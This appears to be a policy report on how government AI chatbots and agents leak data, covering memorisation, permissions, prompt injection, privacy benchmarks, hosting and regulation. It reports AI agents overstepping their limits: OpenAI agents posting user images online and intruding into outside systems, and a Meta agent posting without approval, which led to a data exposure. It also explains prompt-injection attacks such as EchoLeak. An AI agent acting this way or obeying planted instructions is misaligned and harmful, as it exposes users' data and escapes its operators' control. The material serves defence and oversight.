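Differential privacy limits memorisation during training, and it comes with a mathematical guarantee. Suppose D and D′ are two training collections that are identical except for one record. Training involves random choices, so each collection could lead to many different models. A training method M is differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

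Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Including the record cannot make any result much more likely than it would have been without it. The parameter ε (epsilon) sets the limit on this increase, and δ (delta) is a tiny allowance for cases that break the limit. If both were zero, the record would have no effect, so the model could not learn anything from it.

At ε = 2, the factor e^ε is about 7.4. If an attacker initially puts the chance that a certain report was in the training data at 1 in 1,000, nothing they learn from the model should raise that estimate above about 7 in 1,000, ignoring δ. At ε = 8 the factor is about 3,000, and at ε = 16 it is nearly nine million. A supplier's claim of "differential privacy" therefore guarantees very little unless it states ε.

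The usual method changes each training step. Software calculates how each example would change the parameters, shrinks any change above a fixed size, sums the changes and adds random noise. The noise generally hides a detail found in only one example, but not a pattern found in thousands.

Google's one-billion-parameter VaultGemma is useful for measuring this method's drawbacks because its developers used the method for all of pretraining. *VaultGemma* (2025) reports an ε of at most 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. The developers tested about a million training passages for discoverable extraction and found no memorisation, even when they accepted near matches. Every other Gemma model they tested had memorised some text.

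The table compares VaultGemma with Gemma 3, which is an ordinary model of the same size, and with GPT-2 from 2019. The last two rows come from *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, in which Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) had each model write encyclopaedia articles and used software to check what share of the claims was correct.

| Test | VaultGemma (1 billion parameters) | Gemma 3 (1 billion) | GPT-2 (1.5 billion) |
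|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, factual questions | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |
| ARC-Easy, school science questions | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| HellaSwag, choosing how a text continues | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| Correct claims in science articles | 39.5% | 50.4% | 39.1% |
| Correct claims in articles about AI | 43.2% | 51.9% | 27.7% |

VaultGemma's developers conclude that training with differential privacy currently produces models about as useful as those trained without it roughly five years earlier. Such a model might be adequate for sorting forms, but a government would probably not choose it for difficult analysis.

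The guarantee is also limited to single sequences, and the developers note that repeated copies of a sequence count separately. Some documents could appear up to seven times in VaultGemma's training data. For seven copies, the effective ε could be as high as 14, which would raise the factor from 7.4 to about 1.2 million. To protect a source, a department would have to group all the records about that source and protect them as a unit, which requires more noise and reduces accuracy further.

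Using differential privacy only to fine-tune a public model would be cheaper, but the VaultGemma paper warns that this leaves the pretraining data unprotected. This matters less for a department whose secrets are all in the fine-tuning data, though the model would still have trouble learning from them.

In a small experiment, Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-2 on made-up facts for 15 passes. Without privacy protection, the model learned facts that appeared only once in each pass. With differential privacy at ε = 30, a fact had to appear 60 times in each pass for the model to learn it, and at ε = 13 or below the model learned none, even those that appeared 60 times. Much larger collections can give better results, as VaultGemma's scores show. But a department probably wants to fine-tune a model so that it learns rare facts from its files, and differential privacy keeps those facts out.

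### False leaks

A model that has not learned a fact may generate a false claim instead. Ramesh and colleagues also fine-tuned an older open model, GPT-J, on new Wikipedia articles about AI. With ordinary training, 37.7 per cent of the claims it generated were correct. With private training, the figure fell to 33.8 per cent at ε = 16 and 31.6 per cent at ε = 8, although the drop at ε = 16 was too small to rule out chance. The noise spreads probability over more tokens, including wrong ones. The private models also tended to repeat the same false statements, so a detector that looks for disagreement between answers could miss them.

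An invented detail can look exactly like a memorised one, which makes leaks harder to identify. If someone asks for a minister's private phone number, a model may make one up with the right area code and number of digits. Long texts can mislead too. When Ahmed and colleagues tried to extract *A Game of Thrones* from GPT-4.1, the model produced pages with the book's characters and events, but none of the text met their standard for extraction.

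The researchers could rule out coincidence because they required long matches. Phone numbers, names and dates are too short for that. In a country where half of all possible eight-digit phone numbers are in use, about half of the numbers a model invents at random would belong to somebody. To confirm a leak, an investigator has to check that the number matches the record for the right person, not just that someone answers it.

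Only someone with access to the original record can confirm whether the model has repeated it accurately. If the file is secret, the investigator needs the right clearance, and the department may be unable to announce the result without revealing what the file contains. A foreign intelligence service that extracts a list of names cannot easily tell which ones are real, but it could compare the list with other sources, so the department should not rely on the model's mistakes for protection.

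A match does not prove that the model memorised the detail, either. The service might have retrieved it from a document or a stored note, or found it on the public web. The logs of the model's input are therefore the first thing to check, because securing a badly protected folder costs much less than retraining the model.

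## Leaks through document search, memory and agents

A chatbot that searches a department's files can disclose a secret its model never memorised, because the search can add that secret to the model's input.

### Files that too many people can open

Before a well-built document search adds a passage to the model's input, it checks whether the person asking is allowed to open the file, and leaves the passage out if not. The chatbot then shows people only what they could have opened themselves. But the check doesn't detect permissions that were set by mistake, so if someone has accidentally shared a personnel file with the whole agency, passages from it will get through.

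Careless sharing can persist for years, as it did at the US General Services Administration (GSA), which manages federal buildings. *GSA exposed sensitive information to all agency users on Google Drive* (Will, 2026) covers an October 2026 report by the agency's inspector general. Investigators found 116 files containing sensitive information that every GSA user, including contractors, could open. More than half concerned physical security, and some floor plans detailed buildings' weak points. Five contained personal information. The drive holds about 2.5 million documents and the investigators made only a limited search, so there are probably more such files.

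The cause was ordinary file sharing, and no AI system appears to have disclosed any of the files. But a chatbot that searched this drive and followed every permission on it could still have given the floor plans to anyone who asked.

The GSA had already issued guidance that staff should share files only with people who had a business need to know, and avoid sharing with "all GSA". The GSA Office of Inspector General's *Sensitive Information Exposed in GSA's Google Drive* (2025) describes information that was exposed anyway, including courthouse blueprints that showed the grand jury rooms and the server room, and a supplier's full bank account number. In October 2025 the office warned of a similar exposure in Google Groups, the agency's discussion lists. It included Air Force correspondence about the cost and configuration of equipment, so a civilian agency's loose permissions can expose military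 information too.

The GSA had also spent $7.8 million on software meant to detect such files. According to Will, the software could not handle files larger than 15 megabytes, and its search terms missed the rest. About a third of the 116 files contained "for official use only" or a similar phrase, so a simple search for those words might have found nearly 40 of them. The agency could not show that it had fully reviewed the search terms in any year from 2015 to 2024. Its chief information officer, David Shive, accepted the recommendations and said nobody outside the agency had been able to see the files.

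Before chatbots, a file like this had some protection because few people knew it existed. To find it, an employee had to guess its name or a phrase in it. Retrieval that matches passages by meaning removes much of that protection, because an employee who asks how deliveries reach a courthouse may get a passage from its security survey. The employee may not notice that the answer came from a file they should not have seen.

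A department should therefore repair its permissions before it connects a chatbot to its files. It can't do this by reading every document, because one person spending a minute on each would need more than 20 years to check 2.5 million. It would be quicker to withdraw agency-wide sharing from every file and let owners restore it where they can give a reason, although this would frustrate many people for a few weeks.

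### Labels that the software ignores

Permissions control who can open a file. Many organisations also attach sensitivity labels, such as "Confidential", which control what software may do with the file. Customers of Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's office programs, can set a policy that stops the assistant from processing labelled emails and documents, even when the person asking is allowed to read them.

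This policy failed in early 2026. Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) explains that a programming error let Copilot Chat use labelled emails from the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Customers first reported the fault on 21 January, and Microsoft was rolling out a fix by 10 February. It is unclear how long the fault had existed before anyone noticed, or how many organisations it affected. The fault did not affect inboxes, but TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* points out that sent messages presumably include the emails they reply to.

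The harm was probably limited, since Copilot was mostly showing users text they had written or received. It was still a leak in the sense used here, because confidential text reached a system that the organisation had barred from processing it. A user could also have pasted Copilot's summary into an unlabelled document and sent it on without realising that the original was confidential.

The fault was worryingly basic. Office365ITPros notes that confidential emails obviously end up in the Sent Items folder, so checking that folder looks like an easy test. A department that relies on labels should put a labelled dummy message in every folder and file type the chatbot can search, then ask the chatbot about it after each software update.

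The same article shows that Copilot can reveal that protected information exists even when the label works. Its author sent a confidential email about an invented "Project Bunny" and asked Copilot about the project. Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the content because of the label. If the project had been a secret programme, that reply would have confirmed its existence. For the most sensitive files, a chatbot should give the same reply whether it has found a document the user may not see or found nothing.

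### Harmless documents that add up to a secret

Aggregation, in which harmless items combine into a sensitive one, can cause a leak even when every permission and label is correct. In the earlier example, an official added the items to a chat history over a week, but with document search the official doesn't have to supply them.

Suppose a navy's unclassified files include a fuel order, a list of dates on which a crew may not take leave, and a booking for a tugboat. Thousands of people are allowed to open each file. If someone asks the chatbot when a certain ship is likely to sail, the search can collect all three files and the model can infer the departure date, which is secret. The software checks each file separately and correctly allows access, because no file contains the date and so none is labeled secret.

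People have always been able to work this out by hand, but they needed time and some idea of where to look. Officials also cannot review the dangerous combinations in advance, because a collection of 2.5 million documents contains about three trillion pairs and even more groups of three.

*Are LLMs Too Smart for Their Own Good?* (Ahmadi, Green and colleagues, 2024), written from inside a US defence contractor, warns that a model can connect facts that no document links explicitly. As an agency adds more files, the whole system may have to move to a higher classification, until its intended users can no longer use it. The paper recommends several separate systems, each with fewer users, instead of one that covers everything.

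Separation limits what any one question can combine. It also prevents useful answers, because an officer planning repairs might have a good reason to look at fuel orders and crew dates together. A department could instead have software or a person check the finished answer, but the reviewer would have to know that the ship's departure date is secret. There seems to be no public case of a government chatbot leaking a secret through aggregation, but such a leak would be hard to spot because the logs would show an employee opening only documents they were allowed to open.

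### Agents that send data outside

An agent can use its tools to send information to places that nobody chose, not just to the person asking.

On 25 September 2026, OpenAI disclosed 53 instances in which its agents had taken images that people had given to ChatGPT and posted them on image-hosting websites. The agents were working inside the company's training and testing systems, not for customers. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents*, described this as the first publicly known example of the company's agents mishandling user data. The links were unlisted, so the public could not browse to them, but anyone who has the address can usually open an unlisted link. OpenAI called the posting "not an appropriate use of this data".

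The images came from users who had not opted out of letting OpenAI train on their data. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s rogue agents leaked 53 user images and hit US agency sites* that OpenAI removes account details before training and filters out names, contact details and account numbers. The company therefore cannot link the images to accounts, which gives the users some privacy but presumably also prevents OpenAI from telling them what happened. People familiar with the company's practices told Reuters that the data might still contain personal details. A face or name badge in a photograph can identify someone even after the account details are removed.

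The agents apparently found the images in the training data, which excludes data from business accounts by default. Business customers' images should therefore not have been there unless an administrator had opted in. An official who photographed a whiteboard and uploaded the picture to a personal account would have had to opt out to get the same protection.

This exclusion would not help with an agent that a department runs itself. The department has connected the agent to its files, so the agent can read them and send them elsewhere without being trained on them. Conrad Stosz of the research organisation Transluce told Mills it was "certainly plausible" that an agent working for a business could take an action that revealed sensitive information.

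*OpenAI rogue agents leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users* (Oreskovic, 2026) reported that OpenAI had not said which sites the images were on, or whether they showed real people or were AI-generated. It was also unclear whether the leak was connected to the agents' July intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI investigates rogue AI agents after ChatGPT user images leaked*, OpenAI would not say when the agents posted the images, except that it was before the company added new safeguards after the July intrusion. By late September the hosting companies had taken down most but not all of the images. OpenAI has not said whether any outsider looked at them, and it expected its wider review of agent activity to last months.

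Governments may learn of such incidents late. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said in September that OpenAI's agents had broken into a government health data portal in June. By his account, OpenAI discovered the break-in in August and reported it on 10 September by email to a general government inbox.

An in-house AI agent at Meta contributed to a data leak in March 2026 without sending any protected data itself. Landymore's *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta* summarises press reports based on internal documents. An engineer asked the agent to analyse a technical question that a colleague had posted on an internal forum, and the agent posted its answer there without the engineer's approval. The answer was wrong, and when another employee followed it, engineers gained access for almost two hours to large amounts of company and user data that they had no permission to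 see. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating.

Meta's spokesperson said that nobody had mishandled user data and that the agent had only answered a question. The employee who acted on the answer knew it came from a bot and could have checked it. That account is fair about who changed the permissions, but it omits that the agent published its answer without approval. The incident is also unusual because a hallucination led to a data leak.

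### Prompt injection

Outsiders can also make an agent leak data through prompt injection, which means planting text in a document, web page or email in the hope that the model will treat it as an instruction. This can work because the operator's instructions, the question and any retrieved documents all reach the model as one text. Developers mark which part is which and train models to treat documents as material to read, but nothing in the basic loop enforces the distinction. Ahmadi and colleagues give the example of an organisation's email assistant that ends up forwarding all of an executive's messages.

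The best-known demonstration is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers at Aim Security made public in June 2025. An attacker could send an employee an ordinary-looking email containing instructions for the assistant. Even if the employee never opened the email, Copilot's search could retrieve it along with internal files when they later asked about something related. The instructions could then lead the model to put confidential details from those files into a web address in its answer. The employee's software fetched that address automatically, as it would to display a picture, which sent the details to the attacker. Microsoft had fixed the flaw before the announcement and said it knew of no affected customers.

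EchoLeak depended on Copilot being able to read text from strangers, read secrets and send data out. The programmer Simon Willison has called this combination the "lethal trifecta". Removing any one of these abilities blocks this kind of theft. An assistant that summarises letters from the public is fairly safe if it has no access to internal files, although a planted instruction could still spoil the summary. One that searches secret files is safer if it never reads incoming mail.

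The ability to send data out is the easiest to overlook. Copilot could leak data without permission to send email, because fetching a picture was enough. A web search can also leak a secret through its search terms. Isolating the network blocks routes to the internet, but an agent could still pass a secret to someone on the same network who has no need to know it.

Filters that look for planted instructions are useful but not enough on their own. If a filter stops 99 per cent of attempts, and the attempts are independent, an attacker who sends 100 differently worded emails has a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one through. An embassy with a public email address can't limit how many emails it receives.

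Telling the agent to use less information has a similar weakness. *GapLeak* (2026) distinguishes between what a web agent may use and what it can reach. Suppose an agent has permission to use a traveller's name and dates, but the booking site also asks for a passport number. The agent may look for the number in a folder that it can open but has no permission to use. A malicious site can deliberately ask for such extra information, then prompt the agent to submit what it has collected. In the paper's experiments, telling agents to use only the necessary data reduced these disclosures but did not eliminate them, and the agents completed fewer tasks. Removing the agent's access to the folder is safer.

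### Tests of whether agents keep information in its place

Even without an attacker, an agent has to judge what information to include in a message. Most tests of this judgment are based on contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004. It holds that information should flow only in ways allowed by the setting in which people shared it. Whether a flow is acceptable depends on who sends the information, whom it is about, who receives it and on what terms. A patient expects a doctor to describe an illness to a specialist, but not to the patient's employer. Because the information is the same in both cases, a label on it can't determine whether sharing it is acceptable.

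To test an agent for leaks, researchers give it a task and a store of information. The task requires some of the information, and passing on the rest would be wrong. The researchers then check which details appear in what the agent sends.

PrivacyLens, a 2024 test by Yijia Shao and colleagues, found that GPT-4 leaked sensitive information in 26 per cent of cases and Llama 3 70B in 39 per cent, even with instructions to protect privacy. The models' answers to direct questions about privacy did not match their behaviour during tasks, so a department learns little by quizzing a model on its disclosure rules. *AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, 2025) similarly found that agents working on simulated websites tended to use private details that the task did not require, though extra instructions reduced this.

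Another test, CIMemories, covers assistants that remember their users. It uses invented people with detailed personal histories and sets tasks such as applying for a bank loan or writing to a landlord. Mentioning a medical history in the loan application counts as a violation. Small lapses add up over many tasks. In *It Takes Two* (2026), a small open model had wrongly disclosed about 26 per cent of the details at least once after 48 tasks. Special training kept the figure below 5 per cent. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) found that fine-tuning models to be more helpful can make them worse at protecting privacy. One such model might mention an inheritance dispute in a visa application.

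The problem persists in newer models. *Capable but Careless* (2026) tested fifteen agents that operate a computer as a person would. On average, they scored 69 per cent for usefulness and 68 per cent for leakage. Among those that scored above 75 per cent for usefulness, leakage on the tasks they attempted ranged from 14 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7 to 98 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.4 leaked relatively little, but mainly because it refused many tasks.

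*CI-Work* (2026) simulates office communication, which is closer to a department's daily work. Violation rates ranged from 16 per cent for DeepSeek-R1 to 51 per cent for Grok 3. Models that passed on more necessary information also tended to leak more, though the correlation was modest, at about 0.4.

The most recent figures for a leading model come from *AgentCIScope* (2026), which has 936 tasks. An agent built on GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's own software kit completed 97 per cent of the tasks and leaked data on 45 per cent. Leakage also depended on the surrounding software. Astra leaked less in OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, than with OpenAI's kit, but Claude Opus 5 leaked more in OpenClaw than in Anthropic's Claude Code. This is another reason to test the whole service and not just the model.

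Astra leaked on 45 per cent of tasks when each was run once, and on 54 per cent at least once when each was run five times. If leaks were random from run to run, the second figure would have been about 95 per cent. Most of the leaks must therefore recur on the same tasks, so a department that tests its routine tasks beforehand should find most of the ones that cause leaks.

Reducing leaks usually costs some usefulness. *HEAMS* (2026) compared several memory systems on 729 tasks, with these results:

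| Set-up | Forbidden details disclosed | Permitted details included | Helpful replies with no leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 1.2% | 26.5% | 33.2% |
| Stored details placed in the input | 50.8% | 96.5% | 29.1% |
| Mem0 | 50.2% | 84.6% | 22.8% |
| Letta | 45.5% | 78.3% | 23.2% |
| HippoRAG | 53.3% | 96.1% | 26.8% |
| MilaMem | 35.3% | 63.1% | 30.9% |
| MilaMem, recalling only what the task needs | 16.7% | 57.5% | 46.0% |

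The last column is the most useful for a cautious buyer. An assistant without any memory produced more replies that were both helpful and free of leaks than any of the ordinary memory systems. Only MilaMem with a rule on recall did better. That rule more than halved the leaks and reduced permitted detail by less than six points, but the system still leaked something on 32 per cent of the tasks.

Cruder remedies can reduce usefulness far more. In *MPCI-Bench* (2026), which covers the sharing of images, telling a Mistral model to reason before acting cut its leakage from 82 to 9 per cent, but also cut its usefulness to 13 per cent because it refused so often. A prompt specifically about privacy norms gave a better balance.

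### How far the tests resemble need-to-know rules

Under both contextual integrity and need-to-know, whether someone should have a particular fact depends on the recipient and the purpose, and being generally trustworthy is not enough. But tests of contextual integrity mostly concern personal details such as health and money, and their makers decide what is appropriate to share, sometimes with a model's help. *CI-Work* used GPT-5.2 both to write its cases and to grade them. In government, the office that owns a document normally decides who may see it, so a department writing its own test could take the correct answers from existing access lists, provided the lists are accurate.

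*PiSAs* (2026) comes closest to testing need-to-know, because its systems serve several users with different rights. Many of the violations involved information that was appropriate to the task but reached a user who should not have had it. *PiSAs* excludes one set-up from part of its analysis because all the users shared a single agent and everything was visible to everyone. A team assistant with one shared memory would have the same problem if the team's members worked on different secret programmes.

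The tests also give the agent the sensitive information at the start and measure whether the agent discloses it. Where possible, a secure system should not depend on the model to withhold information. If a user has no right to a file, the software should keep the file out of the model's input so that the model can't disclose it.

Permission checks do not prevent a leak when the user is entitled to the information and the recipient is not. In the invented embassy case, four officers had access to the note that named the contact. Suppose one of them asks the chatbot for a summary to send to a colleague at another agency. Every permission check passes, so the colleague will see the name if the model includes it and the officer does not notice. Software could compare the recipient with the access list of each file behind the draft and warn the officer before the message goes out. But it would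 raise many false alarms, because most summaries that draw on a restricted file do not repeat the part that made it sensitive.

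## Secure hosting and government approval

If a department can't rely on its users or its model to withhold information, it can still limit where that information goes. It can control which computers the chatbot runs on, what the provider keeps, which files the chatbot can search, and what text can leave the system.

### Hosting and filtering

An ordinary commercial cloud stores many customers' data on the same computers and uses software to keep it separate. A government cloud runs on computers reserved for public bodies, usually located in the country and managed by vetted staff. There, a fault like ChatGPT's caching bug could expose an official's chats only to other officials.

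The provider's engineers may also have access to the machines. ProPublica reported in July 2025 that Microsoft had for years used engineers in China to help maintain Pentagon cloud systems, including some at Impact Level 5. American "digital escorts" supervised the engineers but often lacked the skill to judge their work. Microsoft said it would stop using China-based engineers for this work.

SIPRNet and JWICS, the US networks for secret and top-secret material, are cut off from the public internet, and a chatbot there runs on a copy of the model inside the network. Staff on such a network can't paste a document into a public chatbot, and a planted instruction can't make the software leak secrets by including them in a request to an outside web address. But isolation doesn't stop authorised users from leaking files. Chelsea Manning, an army intelligence analyst with an authorised account,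 copied hundreds of thousands of files from classified networks in 2010 and gave them to WikiLeaks. Document search would make such files easier to find.

Staff bring reports from the internet into classified networks, and a report can contain a hidden instruction planted for the chatbot. Because the network is isolated, the instruction could not make the chatbot send secrets to a foreign service, but it could still make it distort a summary or misdirect a message inside the network. Isolation may also increase hallucination, because the chatbot cannot search the web, which often exposes invented names.

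Under a no-retention agreement, the provider deletes each question and answer after processing them, so it has no stored chats for a later attacker to steal or a court to order preserved. The text is still readable on the provider's servers while the model processes it, and copies remain in the department's chat history and in any emails the user sends that contain it.

A US department can't simply delete its own copies of chats, because federal law requires it to keep records of official business. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* explains that using a chatbot does not in itself create a federal record, but an answer may become one if staff rely on it in a decision, circulate it or put it into an agency system. *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says* (Will, 2026) reported in August that AI use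 for "personal convenience" is exempt. A chat that shaped a decision may therefore have to stay on file, where it needs as much protection as the documents it contains. If the department deletes the other chats, inspectors can't sample them.

Access checks can fail when they rely on outdated permissions. Some systems copy each file's permissions into the search index. If the index updates once a week, an analyst who leaves a project on Monday may still get its files through the chatbot on Thursday. Checking the original file's permissions at the time of each search prevents this but makes searches somewhat slower. The check also has to use the identity of the person asking. If the chatbot searches through its own account, which can open everything, then in effect every user can too. Even a correct and timely check lets through files whose permissions were set carelessly, and files that are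 harmless individually but reveal a secret when combined.

An outbound filter checks text before it leaves, whether a user is pasting it into a website or an agent is sending it. The filter scans for sensitivity labels, patterns such as Social Security numbers, or passages that match protected documents. It can block what it finds or only give a warning. The Department of Homeland Security's filter warned about the CISA director's uploads but apparently did not stop them.

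Filters that block protected material also block many harmless messages. In a hypothetical agency, staff send 100,000 messages a day, 20 of which contain protected material. A filter catches 95 per cent of those and wrongly stops 1 per cent of the rest. It blocks 19 leaks and about 1,000 harmless messages, so 98 per cent of its alarms are false, and staff will soon press for a looser setting. Most filters also miss protected material that has been reworded or photographed from the screen.

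### What FedRAMP and Impact Level 5 examine

US agencies rely largely on security approvals to decide whether to trust a hosted service. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) reviews cloud services so that many agencies can reuse the results, and the Defense Department adds its own Impact Levels.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP 20x Initiative Promises Major Changes for Federal Cloud Service Providers* (2025) describes the traditional FedRAMP path as an agency approval based on Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue of controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The controls cover areas such as who can log in, how the service encrypts data, what it logs and how the provider responds to a break-in. They also cover "integrity", which in security means that nobody has altered the data without permission. A false statement generated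 by a model meets that definition if the service delivers it unaltered.

FedRAMP has a fast track for chatbots, and its entry conditions are public. The council of federal chief information officers requested it "urgently" in August 2025, according to GSA (2025). To qualify under the criteria that FedRAMP (2025) published that month, a chatbot needed:

- business features such as single sign-on and access control by role
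- a guarantee that customers' data would stay separate and protected
- demand from at least five large agencies, or the council's recommendation
- a place on a government purchasing schedule
- the ability to meet the requirements for authorisation within two months

None of the conditions concerned the accuracy of answers. The first product on the list was ChatGPT Enterprise, which OpenAI planned to take through a "low" authorisation. That level has the fewest security controls, although agencies can ask for more, according to Federal News Network's *CIO council building list of ‘top-tier’ services amid FedRAMP reforms* (2025). Approval also does not guarantee complete security. FedRAMP (2025) wrote that its final reviews now focus on giving agencies the information to weigh risks, instead of trying to eliminate all risk.

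ChatGPT Mil and Grok needed Impact Level 5 authorisation to join GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's chatbot platform. Vincent describes Impact Levels as a way to ensure that cloud hosting is safe and complies with policy. Level 5 is the highest level for systems that store and process sensitive unclassified data. Defense One, a defence news site, reported that ChatGPT Mil's approval came after "months of security testing".

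Gemini has the same accreditation, so accreditation can't help a user choose the most accurate of the three models. An upgrade that doubled a model's hallucination rate would not necessarily affect its accreditation if the data stayed as well protected.

The Pentagon knew about the accuracy problem. FedTech's *4 Primary Security Risks to Mitigate in GenAI Solutions* (2025) reports that in late 2024 Task Force Lima, which the department set up to evaluate generative AI, named hallucination and limited testing methods among four important limitations. The department may have tested the accuracy of ChatGPT Mil and Grok since then, but its launch announcements included no test results.

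The main US policy on how agencies use AI treats accepting the risk of an AI use as a separate process from authorising the information system. Russell Vought, who directs the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), set out this policy in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, a memo known as M-25-21 (Vought, 2025). The memo's definition of AI risk includes inaccurate or misleading outputs but excludes the confidentiality of the data that goes into a model. An agency that has a FedRAMP certificate must therefore still decide whether to accept the risk of the AI use.

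### US rules on accuracy

NIST's *Generative AI Profile* (AI 600-1), published in July 2024, describes twelve risks. They include confabulation, NIST's term for hallucination, and data privacy, which covers leaks of personal or sensitive data. The profile's many suggested actions include verifying the sources and citations in a system's output before deployment and during use, and trying to make the model reveal its training data. The profile is voluntary and sets no acceptable error rate.

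M-25-21 is binding, though its testing duties apply only to "high-impact" AI. That means AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on matters such as civil rights, access to government programmes, health or public safety. The agency must:

- test the AI before deployment in a way that reflects real conditions
- assess its likely effects, and have someone who did not develop it review the assessment
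- monitor its performance and train the people who operate it
- provide suitable human oversight, and a human review for people affected by its decisions where appropriate

An official must sign to accept the risk. An agency that can't examine the model itself must test it another way, for example by asking the service questions and reviewing the answers. If a use does not comply, the agency must stop it. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document all this.

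Vought set no minimum accuracy, so each agency decides what is good enough. Small, short pilots are exempt if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them. The officer can also waive a requirement that would increase risk overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations", but the agency must normally publish a summary of each waiver.

Whether AI counts as high-impact depends largely on the words "principal basis". Under M-25-21, AI is presumed to be high-impact if it is a principal basis for screening job applicants, and human oversight alone does not change that. Yet the government's personnel office advised in August 2026 that AI that supports the evaluation of applicants probably falls outside the category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). If a chatbot ranks 300 applicants and a manager reads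 only the top 20, the manager formally makes the choice, but the ranking has already eliminated 280 people. The grant notices might also have fallen outside the category, because the health department could argue that it based its decision on policy and not on the references.

A second OMB memo, M-26-04, deals with truthfulness directly. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) implements an executive order against "woke AI", and much of it concerns political bias. It also requires new contracts for language models to address whether the models answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.

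Read literally, the first of these terms would put every supplier in breach, since every current model produces some false statements. The memo doesn't set an acceptable rate. Agencies must at least request an acceptable-use policy, a summary card for the model, system or data, user guides, and a way to report bad answers to the supplier. Agencies that want more assurance may also request other items, including accuracy scores. The system card for GPT-6 Astra would probably satisfy the minimum, although it barely describes how OpenAI measured hallucination.

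The memo also does not cover AI that a contractor chooses to use incidentally for administrative purposes. An agency might interpret that exemption to include a consultancy report with invented references, like the one Deloitte wrote in Australia.

Some less prominent terms could be more useful. By 11 March 2026, agencies had to set up a way for staff to report answers that break the truthfulness terms, which could give agencies incident data that nobody has now. Agencies can also make the terms a condition of payment and end the contract if the supplier refuses to correct a problem.

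Both memos appear to be in force in December 2026. OMB still listed them in July with no replacement, and the personnel office was applying the high-impact test in late August. M-26-04 lapses on 11 December 2027 unless OMB extends it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Memorandum on increasing public trust in artificial intelligence through unbiased AI principles*.

### The exemption for national security systems

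Neither memo binds national security systems, although OMB encourages agencies to apply M-26-04 to them where practicable. The House Republican Policy Committee (2026) summarises the legal definition of these systems as federal information systems that involve weapons, intelligence activities, cryptology for national security or command of military forces. Intelligence agencies are exempt from the high-impact rules whatever system they use.

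OMB (2024) defended an earlier version of this exemption partly by arguing that other policies already set governance requirements and "stringent cybersecurity controls" for these systems. Such controls are a reasonable response to concerns about leaks, but they do not make a model's summaries accurate. The Biden-era memorandum NSM-25 and its accompanying framework partly filled this gap by requiring testing and human oversight for high-impact national security uses.

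President Trump rescinded NSM-25 on 5 June 2026. Its replacement, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), requires a new policy on governing AI in national security systems within 90 days (by 3 September) and standard testing methods within 120 days (by 3 October). It is unclear whether officials met either deadline, and some of the results may be classified.

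The new policy is supposed to match M-25-21 as far as appropriate, so similar duties may return. For now, NSPM-11 is vague on hallucination. It requires AI to be reliable, which it defines as performing "as required, without failure, under given conditions", but it never mentions accuracy or false answers. It does list data "spillage" among the incidents agencies must prepare for. It also tells agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available "without delay", which will not encourage long tests.

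It is hard to tell whether GenAI.mil falls under M-25-21's exemption for national security systems. Filling in travel forms is ordinary administration, but Impact Level 5 also covers unclassified national security systems, so the exemption might apply to only some of the platform's uses. Even where M-25-21 applies, the Defense Department does not have to publish an inventory of its AI uses, so outsiders can't easily find out whether it treats any use of the chatbots as high-impact.

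### Britain and Australia

Britain relies mostly on guidance. The government's AI Playbook, published in February 2025, sets out ten principles for civil servants, including understanding AI's limitations, using it securely, and keeping meaningful human control at the right stages. The playbook is not legally binding and, unlike the American rules, does not require departments to stop a high-impact use that fails to comply.

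Australia's approach is closer to the American one. The second version of its policy for the responsible use of AI in government took effect on 15 December 2025, with some duties starting later. Agencies must keep a register of AI uses, make someone accountable for each use, and assess the impact of those that meet the policy's risk criteria.

The Australian policy excludes the defence portfolio and the national intelligence community, and Britain's Ministry of Defence has its own directive on dependable AI. Neither government's general policy sets a maximum error rate for a chatbot.

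### What auditors have found

Auditors have found gaps even in agencies' basic records of their AI use. In December 2023 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits US agencies for Congress, reported that 15 of 20 agencies had incomplete or inaccurate AI inventories. In July 2025 it found that generative AI uses at 11 agencies had grown from 32 to 282 in a year. Officials told the GAO that they had trouble complying with existing federal policies and keeping their own AI rules up to date.

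In January 2026, the inspector general of the Department of Veterans Affairs warned that the department's health service had no formal mechanism for identifying, tracking and resolving the risks that chatbots pose to patients. This is more worrying than an untidy inventory because a chatbot that omits a drug from a summary can harm a patient directly.

In a March 2024 report, Britain's National Audit Office found that 37 per cent of the 87 government bodies it surveyed had deployed AI, but only 21 per cent had a strategy for it. A parliamentary committee later criticised departments for having published only 33 records of the algorithmic tools they use by January 2025.

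These audits mainly checked whether agencies had the right lists, plans and procedures. None measured how often a chatbot's answers were wrong, and all came before the April 2026 deadline for high-impact AI, so they can't show whether agencies met it.

### Whether the rules are too weak or too slow

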